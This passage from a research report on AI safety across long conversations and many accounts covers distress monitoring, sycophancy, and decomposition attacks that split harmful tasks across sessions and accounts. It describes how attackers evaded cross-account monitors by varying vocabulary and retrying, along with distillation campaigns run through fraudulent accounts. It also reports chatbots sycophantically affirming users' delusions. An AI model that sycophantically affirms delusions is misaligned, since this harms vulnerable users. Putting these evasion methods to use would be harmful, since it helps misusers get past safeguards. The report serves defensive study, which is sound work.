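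Its sensitivity per turn was much lower, at 57%. In 264 risky conversations, its first flag came at the turn the psychologists had marked in 55.3% of cases, earlier in 1.9% and later in 34.8%. It never flagged the other 8%. The psychologists also disagreed with one another about timing. In 426 conversations where at least two of them saw risk, they agreed on the exact turn it began in 61.3% of cases and were more than one turn apart in 25.4%.

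A rule that must act at a particular turn therefore has no firm target. If experts agree on the exact turn only about three times in five, a monitor could be as good as another expert and still seem wrong in roughly two conversations out of five. The reference labels also marked a turn as risky if even one psychologist flagged it, and this most cautious reading may make the system look late. A fairer test would accept any flag between the earliest and latest turns the experts chose, much like the harm windows in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark.

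Developers can also choose responses that don't depend on exact timing, as a call to the police does. A warmer tone or a question about how the person is coping does almost no harm if it comes two turns early, and usually still helps if it comes two turns late. But late flags remain a serious problem when someone is in immediate danger, and a fifth of the system's first flags came at least two turns late.

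The turn is probably even harder to identify for dependence or delusion. People often put suicidal thoughts into words at some point, but there may be no first message that shows a person has become too reliant on a chatbot. A monitor for dependence would have to look for a trend over weeks, whereas Areias and colleagues studied single conversations.

### Bringing the conversation back to reality

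If unsupported premises accumulate during a conversation, a developer could regularly insert prompts meant to bring the model back to reality. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) compared this approach, called periodic grounding, with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. Each of nine invented users had one 12-turn conversation under each condition, for a total of 27 conversations.

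Language models rated how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did no better than the single instruction, with a difference of 0.03 points and an interval from 0.20 in favour of grounding to 0.18 against it. The pilot provides some evidence for intervening but none for preferring repeated reminders. Because it used nine invented users, it is very weak evidence about real people.

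Corrections may also wear off. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) told models to be honest midway through conversations with simulated users. The models pushed back, then returned to agreeing within a few turns. They criticised the same claims correctly when shown them in isolation.

This small test, mostly on one model, suggests a remedy contrary to the usual advice to read the whole history. A provider could send the central claim to a second model that has not seen the conversation, then give that model's assessment to the chatbot. In the opening example, the second model might point out that two people falling silent is weak evidence that they are reading someone's messages.

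### What developers have changed

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The company promised to strengthen its safeguards within long conversations and across separate ones.

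By October 2025, OpenAI was reporting over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. Compliance with its rules on emotional dependence had risen from 50% to 97%. In May 2026, when it announced the safety summaries described earlier, OpenAI said safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates and didn't say whether it meant percentage points. A score above 95% can't rise by 50%, so the second set of tests must have been harder or measured something else.

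The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets an adult user name a contact whom the company may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. ChatGPT first tells the user that the contact may be alerted and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact learns from the alert that self-harm came up but receives no chat details.

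These measures have drawn criticism. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that setting up the contact could be difficult for someone in crisis. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk.

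Anthropic has added a classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources when a conversation suggests suicidal thoughts. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios about suicide and self-harm. The earlier Opus 4.1 did so in 56% of the longer scenarios.

In another test, new models received older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and testers sometimes found its pushback excessive. The scores are low partly because some of the old conversations may not have needed correcting. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus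 4.6 when giving relationship advice.

Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18.

### Thresholds for offering support

A provider can usually link these conversations more easily than an attacker's, because someone in distress has little reason to spread messages over several accounts. The 19 people in the chat logs averaged about 250 conversations each, and the median conversation had only 14 messages, so most of the pattern would be visible in the account's history but not in a single chat. Starting a new chat does not necessarily break the pattern. One user pasted the same text into many conversations to restore the chatbot's personality.

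The costs of acting are different too. The earlier formula for misuse uses the cost of a false alarm (F), the cost of the harm (M) and the chance that acting prevents it (a). A response to distress can also make things worse, so the formula needs another term, h, for the chance that the response causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. The provider should act when the probability of danger is above:

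F ÷ (F + (a − h) × M)

If h is at least as large as a, no probability is high enough. The table uses invented values, counting one needless helpline banner as 1 unit and the harm as 10,000 units.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Prevents harm | Causes harm | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Message to a chosen contact | 200 | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Police visit | 2,000 | 15% | 10% | 80% |
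| Ending the conversation | 20 | 1% | 2% | never |

Even a banner needs a reasonably accurate detector. If one conversation in 1,000 involves serious danger, a detector with 92% sensitivity and a 15% false positive rate would be correct in only about one flag in 160, below the 1% threshold. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because the safe conversations in that test also came from accounts of mental health problems. At a rate of 1.5%, about 6% of flags would be correct. In this example, that would justify a banner but not a message to a friend, so it seems necessary for a human to review the conversation before a friend is contacted.

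The last row of the table matters most for people who have confided in nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who described her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died. Ending a conversation like hers may cut off the only place where the person talks about the danger, but if the chatbot only listens, nobody who could help finds out.

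Anthropic tells Claude not to use its ability to end conversations when a user may be at imminent risk. A model can keep talking to the user and still refuse to describe methods of self-harm. Policies on violence are much stricter. OpenAI bans users who seek its tools' help in committing violence and may contact the police. It said in its August 2025 statement that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

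### Privacy, choice and cause

To notice that someone is getting worse, a company has to keep a record of some of the most private things they have written. Akpinar and colleagues suggest scoring only the model's replies, restricting access to the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed. This only partly protects privacy, because a reply that consoles someone about suicidal thoughts reveals those thoughts. Summaries can also be wrong. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a false note about a person's mental state could affect later conversations.

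Trusted Contact protects privacy better than alerting someone without the user's permission, because users choose to set it up and know who the company may contact. But it does nothing for users who never set it up, who may include the most isolated. Alerts without permission would cover more users, but some might then stop confiding in the chatbot.

Another objection is that adults are entitled to role-play, odd theories and AI companionship. Li and colleagues point out that good advice is often meant to change people's beliefs, and that in some studies people felt less lonely just after using a companion chatbot. This is a strong argument against limiting how long someone may talk or which beliefs they may discuss, but a weaker one against changing the model's own conduct. A company can stop its model from sincerely claiming to be conscious, or from promising to agree regardless of the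 evidence, without restricting anyone's freedom.

Cases are harder when users want the model to make their decisions for them. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that people voluntarily handed Claude decisions about their lives and that Claude went along with it. Training may contribute, since the model Anthropic used to rate replies sometimes gave higher ratings to those that could weaken a user's independence. A modest response would be for the model to ask what the user thinks before giving an opinion, which leaves the choice with the user.

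The case for intervention is weakest on cause. People who are already unwell may talk to chatbots more, and Li and colleagues note that using an assistant could contribute to isolation, be a response to it, or both. The 19 people in the chat logs were not a representative sample. Chatbots can also help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did.

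The replay experiments show that changing the conversation history can make a model's replies worse, but not how much those replies affect what happens to users. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid drastic measures. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a helpline number or let a model keep endorsing a delusion, because giving the number or correcting the model has few downsides even if the chatbot turns out to be a minor cause. Providers could learn more by randomly assigning consenting users to different supportive responses and asking them months later how they are.

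## Which messages belong together: sessions, accounts and groups of accounts

A person in distress usually keeps one account, so a provider can easily add up their messages, but someone trying to stay below a limit has good reason to use several accounts. Every total therefore depends on linkage, which means knowing which messages, sessions or accounts belong to the same person or group.

Suppose a stalker needs four facts to find the teacher's house, and the provider refuses to give the fourth. The table shows the total the provider would reach under each of three ways of counting.

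| Whose messages the provider adds | Stalker, four chats on one account | Stalker, four accounts | Four parents, one question each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each account separately | 4 (refuse) | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone together | 4 (refuse) | 4 (refuse) | 4 (refuse) |

The provider misses the total if the counting unit is so small that it splits one person's activity, and refuses someone who asked a single harmless question if the unit is so large that it merges strangers. The last two columns match in every row, so no counting unit can separate a stalker with four accounts from four parents. The provider needs other evidence about who is behind the accounts.

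### From sessions to accounts

Counting risk by session lets a user split related messages just by opening a new chat. Merging different people's messages is rarer at this level, but it happens when a family shares a tablet and one person continues another's conversation.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task across sessions. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, one of which was to build a kit for stealing passwords by email. They sent each task in one message, over several turns of one session, or in pieces, with each piece in a new session. The attacker obtained at least half the items on a checklist for the finished product in 18.7% of single-message runs, 26% of single-session runs and 37.4% of runs spread over several sessions. Using several sessions did not make two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, meaningfully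 easier to exploit.

Isak and Dressman's monitor keeps a capability ledger for each user ID and flags the account when the user has obtained a set share of the pieces of any listed attack. A running summary of past sessions would take less space, but they argue that it could drop a piece that looks harmless until its counterpart appears weeks later.

An account can also combine messages from different people, because families share subscriptions and companies route many customers through one account. Suppose an attack needs four pieces, and an ordinary person has a 10% chance of asking for each one in a given year. If these chances are independent, one person has a 0.01% chance of asking for all four. If ten people share the account, the chance that at least one of them asks for any particular piece rises to 65%, and the chance that the group asks for all four is about 18%. A ledger could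 flag that account even though nobody using it did anything unusual.

Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker stays on one account. Brown and colleagues make a similar assumption in their 2025 benchmark, but note that switching accounts has drawbacks. The attacker has to set up each account, perhaps with a new payment method, and the switching itself may look odd. Counting by account is still worthwhile because many people who misuse a service won't go to that trouble.

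### Accounts that work together

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case where the company had plenty of evidence to connect accounts. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other technical details of the requests, and in DeepSeek's case it also noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

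One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Assessing each account separately would divide the campaign's requests among many accounts, while treating the whole network as one user would blame customers who had only bought access from a reseller. Banning accounts didn't end the problem, because the networks replaced them.

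A more careful attacker might leave no such clues, and the provider would have only the questions to examine. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this case by planting 50 coordinated accounts among real ones from WildChat, treating each internet address as an account. The software looked for groups of accounts whose questions in a given week were unusual when taken together.

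Harmless users also form such groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week.

Khilar held back 17 weeks of data for a final test. The best detector caught an undisguised campaign every time. When ordinary questions made up half of the campaign, it caught between 50% and 96%, depending on the set-up. It raised false alarms in at most about 2% of the test periods that contained no campaign. However, it raised an alarm every time ten accounts ran a mathematics benchmark for a harmless purpose, because it detects coordination whatever its purpose.

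The planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of those in each test. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or below. The method did much better when it was given 30% of a campaign's accounts. It then identified 96% to 100% of the full set, although this test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size and could choose an ideal threshold. Comparing questions therefore seems more useful for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts once investigators have linked some of them than for finding the first link.

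Relays, which pass on requests from real customers, are probably the hardest case. Khilar cites a September 2026 report by Anthropic about a relay that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If each account's traffic looks exactly like a real user's, no analysis of the questions can identify the relay. Real relays may be easier to identify, for example because one account jumps between several customers' conversations, but Khilar did not test any.

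Disposable accounts cause similar problems outside chatbots. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) presents a method that ranks accounts by how often they take part in suspicious activity, but warns that it may miss one-off attacks and identities that nobody can link.

### A monitor that compares accounts as requests arrive

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a monitor that searches for related requests across all accounts before the model answers. It works in four steps:

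1. A language model reads the current request and its conversation, and scores how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. Software converts them into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of related requests. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, whichever accounts they came from.
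4. If the current request is fairly suspicious, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to enough, a second language model reads the request alongside the stored ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Suppose five accounts each send a related request that scores 0.4, below the refusal threshold of 0.7. If the system escalates when a cluster's five highest scores total at least 1.8, the fifth request brings the total to 2.0 and the second model reads all five. This is the earlier rule of adding up only the highest few scores, applied to a subject instead of a session.

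By design, the clusters can include similar requests from unrelated people, so the second model has to judge whether the requests form one plan. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. That helps against an attacker with many accounts, but a popular harmless subject will also produce similar requests from many sessions.

Brown and colleagues hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises among conversations from ordinary programming and web-browsing agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

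| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor compares | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Requests across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Requests across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
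| 100 | Requests across accounts, lower thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts clearly helped in these tests and caught attacks up to 31% sooner. But even the harder test had one harmful conversation for every hundred harmless ones. At the earlier assumed rate of ten in a million, there would be about 100,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. With a false positive rate of 1.47% per conversation, the monitor would wrongly refuse requests in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. A provider could raise the thresholds, but the experiment doesn't show how many campaigns the monitor would still catch. On this evidence, using the monitor to choose conversations for review would be safer than letting it refuse requests by itself.

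The added delay is small for about 99% of traffic, because most requests never reach the second model. The other 1% of requests take longer, and many of them probably come from legitimate security specialists, whose work resembles the attacks the monitor is meant to detect.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues had the monitor check several nearby clusters and show the second model only the most suspicious examples.

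The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different IDs. But Brown and colleagues write that "stateful monitoring does not solve distributed misuse", since a determined attacker can still hide the evidence. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026), Sabolić, Basani and colleagues also found that clustering helps against repeated attempts but does not reliably stop them.

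### When nothing visible connects the accounts

Suppose three new accounts each request a different piece of a three-part harmful task. One attacker might own all three accounts and combine the answers, or three strangers might each use one answer for ordinary work. Sun and colleagues prove that if the requests, account labels and timing are identical in both cases, any monitor limited to that information will behave identically in both. Any rule that stops the attacker would therefore also refuse one of the strangers.

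More sophisticated analysis of the same requests cannot show who will combine the answers, because embeddings, suspicion scores and draft answers all come from information that is the same in both worlds.

#### The best a provider can do with one attempt

Sun and colleagues also calculate how much protection a provider can get for a given number of wrongful refusals. They assume that the attacker asks once for each piece. They also assume that nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from the matched benign requests that other users make for the same piece. Under these conditions, the lowest possible attack success on the least protected task is:

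max(0, 1 − B/D)

- B is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider blocks during one attack campaign.
- D is the number it would have to block to stop every protected task with certainty. To find D, take the piece of each task that has the fewest matched benign requests, and add up those numbers over all the tasks.

The limit exists because the provider can't direct its refusals at the attacker alone. If nine harmless users request the same piece as the attacker, blocking the attacker half the time also blocks each of them half the time, or 4.5 harmless requests on average. The provider blocks the fewest harmless requests by choosing the least requested piece of each task and refusing it to everyone with probability B/D.

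In one example, Sun and colleagues use 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces and match each piece with its own benign request. Stopping every task means blocking one benign request per task, so D is 91. If the provider may block at most 1% of the 365 benign requests, then B is 3.65 and attack success cannot fall below 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. Reducing attack success to zero would mean blocking 91 of the 365 requests, or 25%.

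#### What retries change

If people can ask up to R times for each piece, the limit becomes:

max(0, 1 − β ÷ (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

Here β is the share of benign requests that the provider blocks, counting repeats, and d is D as a share of all matched benign requests, or about 0.249 in the example. With β at 1% and five attempts per piece, the attack success rate cannot fall below about 99%. To stop an attacker who keeps asking, the provider has to refuse all five attempts, and harmless users who keep asking for the same piece also get five refusals.

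Part of this increase depends on how the provider counts refusals. Sun and colleagues show that if five refusals of one harmless user's request count as a single failure, and the provider is allowed to fail 1% of such requests, the limit stays at 96% however often people retry. Counting this way seems closer to the harm done, since the user has lost help with one request.

Retries also give the attacker information, and no way of counting removes this problem. The attacker learns from each refusal which wording or account to avoid, but the provider still doesn't know whether it has stopped an attacker or a harmless user. In simulations, a simple learning program whose only feedback was whether its requests passed reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who kept to one approach.

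#### Why familiar users help

The limit is much less severe if the provider can recognise harmless users. Suppose a firm's programmers ask for the same piece every week from accounts the provider knows, while an attacker always uses a new account. The provider can then answer the familiar accounts and refuse the new one.

Sun and colleagues tested this with their 11,393 matched benign requests. For each task, they chose one piece and refused the first request for it from every unfamiliar account. This stopped every attack and blocked about 0.8% of the benign requests when familiar accounts had made most of them, but the same protection blocked 17.5% when every benign request came from a new account.

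This works only if attackers don't try again. When at most 1% of benign requests could be blocked, a second attempt raised attack success from zero to 37% in the favourable case, and sixteen attempts raised it to 92%. The provider could keep refusing unfamiliar accounts, but then new customers could never become familiar.

#### Ten policies tested

The experiment compared ten policies on the 91 programming tasks. Each could block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. One policy had no defence, for comparison, and another received a correct label for the piece in every request. The other eight ranged from a word-based classifier to language models with records of earlier requests.

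No policy that stayed within both limits robustly stopped the attacks. When there were many matched benign requests and the defences had not seen those kinds of task before, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks after one attempt and all of them after two. In a more favourable set-up, two simple policies reduced attack success to 9% and zero with a single attempt, but one retry raised both rates to about 99%.

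The experiment may make some of these defences look worse than they are. Four of the policies, including one adapted from the monitor by Brown and colleagues, used a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched benign requests opened with a long introduction, so the model never reached the question. A stronger monitor might recognise the pieces much better. The theorem is better evidence of a real limit, because it applies even to a monitor that recognises every piece perfectly.

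### How far the assumptions hold

Providers can sometimes link an attacker's accounts. Anthropic linked thousands of accounts, and it was also able to link Claude sessions in the 2025 espionage campaign. But a provider can report only the campaigns it finds, and a decomposition attack may need very few accounts. In one of the tests where Sun and colleagues used a new account for every request, an attack took about three and a half accounts on average with no defence running, and so few accounts are much easier to keep unlinked than 24,000.

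The assumption that harmless users ask for the same pieces probably holds for ordinary programming and school chemistry, but is doubtful for rare specialist knowledge. In a test with only one matched benign request for each attack request, the best policy within the limits held attack success to 40% after one attempt, but success rose to 84% after five. If no harmless user needs some essential piece, the provider can refuse it to everyone without affecting harmless users. It therefore makes sense to restrict the piece of a dangerous task that harmless users request least and allow the more common ones.

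Attackers may also be careless about making their requests look ordinary. The people testing the cross-account monitor reused variants of their own prompts, and Anthropic saw versions of one prompt tens of thousands of times. This repetition explains how the monitor could succeed despite the theorem, which assumes that there are no such traces.

Real services also rarely let an attacker retry without consequences. A refusal may count towards a suspension, and replacing an account takes time and perhaps money. The theorem doesn't account for either. Its result for one attempt could therefore be more realistic for an attacker with few accounts, and its result for many attempts for one who can buy accounts in bulk.

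A provider may also have evidence from outside the conversations, such as a victim's complaint or a record of what a program did after the model wrote it. Sun and colleagues deliberately exclude such evidence, so their result does not apply to a service that has it.

### What better linkage would cost

#### Proof of identity

The most direct remedy is to check who users are, as banks do. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues suggest that stronger identity or payment checks would make records of individual users more useful. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

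Requiring proof of identity makes it harder for one person to pose as several, but it does not stop several real people from pooling their answers or someone from renting another person's verified account. It also attaches a legal name to a record of private questions. A leak could reveal that someone had asked about an abortion or leaving a violent partner. Some people would stop asking such questions, and others would be shut out because they have no document the provider accepts.

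A privacy-protecting credential could avoid part of this. A separate organisation would check each person once and issue proof that they had not already received a credential. The chatbot provider could use that proof to limit each person to one account without seeing their name. But the organisation would have to handle the documents, and someone's conversations may still reveal who they are.

Checking everyone's identity seems hard to justify when only a few requests need protection. A provider could allow ordinary conversation without identification and check only those who ask for the rare piece of a very dangerous task, as with the permissions for professionals discussed earlier.

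#### A price for new accounts

Charging for accounts works much better against large campaigns than small ones. At $20 each, 20,000 accounts cost $400,000, while the four accounts that a decomposition attack might need cost $80. The same $20 could exclude a student who relies on a free service. A waiting period before new accounts can get help with sensitive requests would spare students the fee, but a patient attacker could open several accounts in advance.

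#### Control over how people use answers

The provider can also keep control of the final step. For a security test, it could run the finished program on its own computers, and only against a network whose owner had agreed. An attacker might collect every answer about the design and still be unable to use the program through that service. The provider needs little information about who the user is, but more about what they are doing. However, companies with confidential systems may not want another firm to run their tests.

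This remedy works better for agents that use tools than for chatbots that answer questions, because once a model has named the park near the teacher's house, the provider cannot control what the user does with the information.

#### Keeping records of everyone

To link requests over time, a monitor has to store them, and if it compares accounts, it has to store information about harmless users too. Deleting the records early helps attackers who are willing to wait, but keeping them for years leaves more data that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

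The contents of the provider's records matter as much as how long it keeps them. A ledger for a short list of dangerous tasks can be limited to the listed pieces of those tasks, so that it holds nothing about people who never ask for one. The cross-account monitor stores excerpts of suspicious conversations, and its second model reads excerpts from several users together. This gives the model more context for its decision but exposes much more of what people wrote.

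Khilar warns that pooling everyone's queries can also leak information through the monitor's decisions. Suppose a service normally answers a question about C but refuses it after other people have asked about A and B. A user who knows this could infer from a refusal that somebody had recently asked about A and B.

#### Acting on an uncertain link

A provider that is 80% sure two accounts have the same owner could reasonably combine their totals when deciding whether to investigate. If it suspended both accounts at that level of confidence, it would treat unrelated people as one user in a fifth of cases. Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement, partly because harmless benchmark runs closely resemble distillation.

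The provider could also test a suspected link by slowing a group of accounts at randomly chosen times and watching whether their work moves elsewhere. In Khilar's simulations, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its work. It also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams that had backup accounts, and running it would slow down honest customers.

Anthropic now shares technical signs of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Similar sharing could help against an attacker who gets one piece from each of two companies, since neither company would otherwise see both requests. But a mistaken link could then lock a person out of several services, and an appeal to one company might not correct the others' records.
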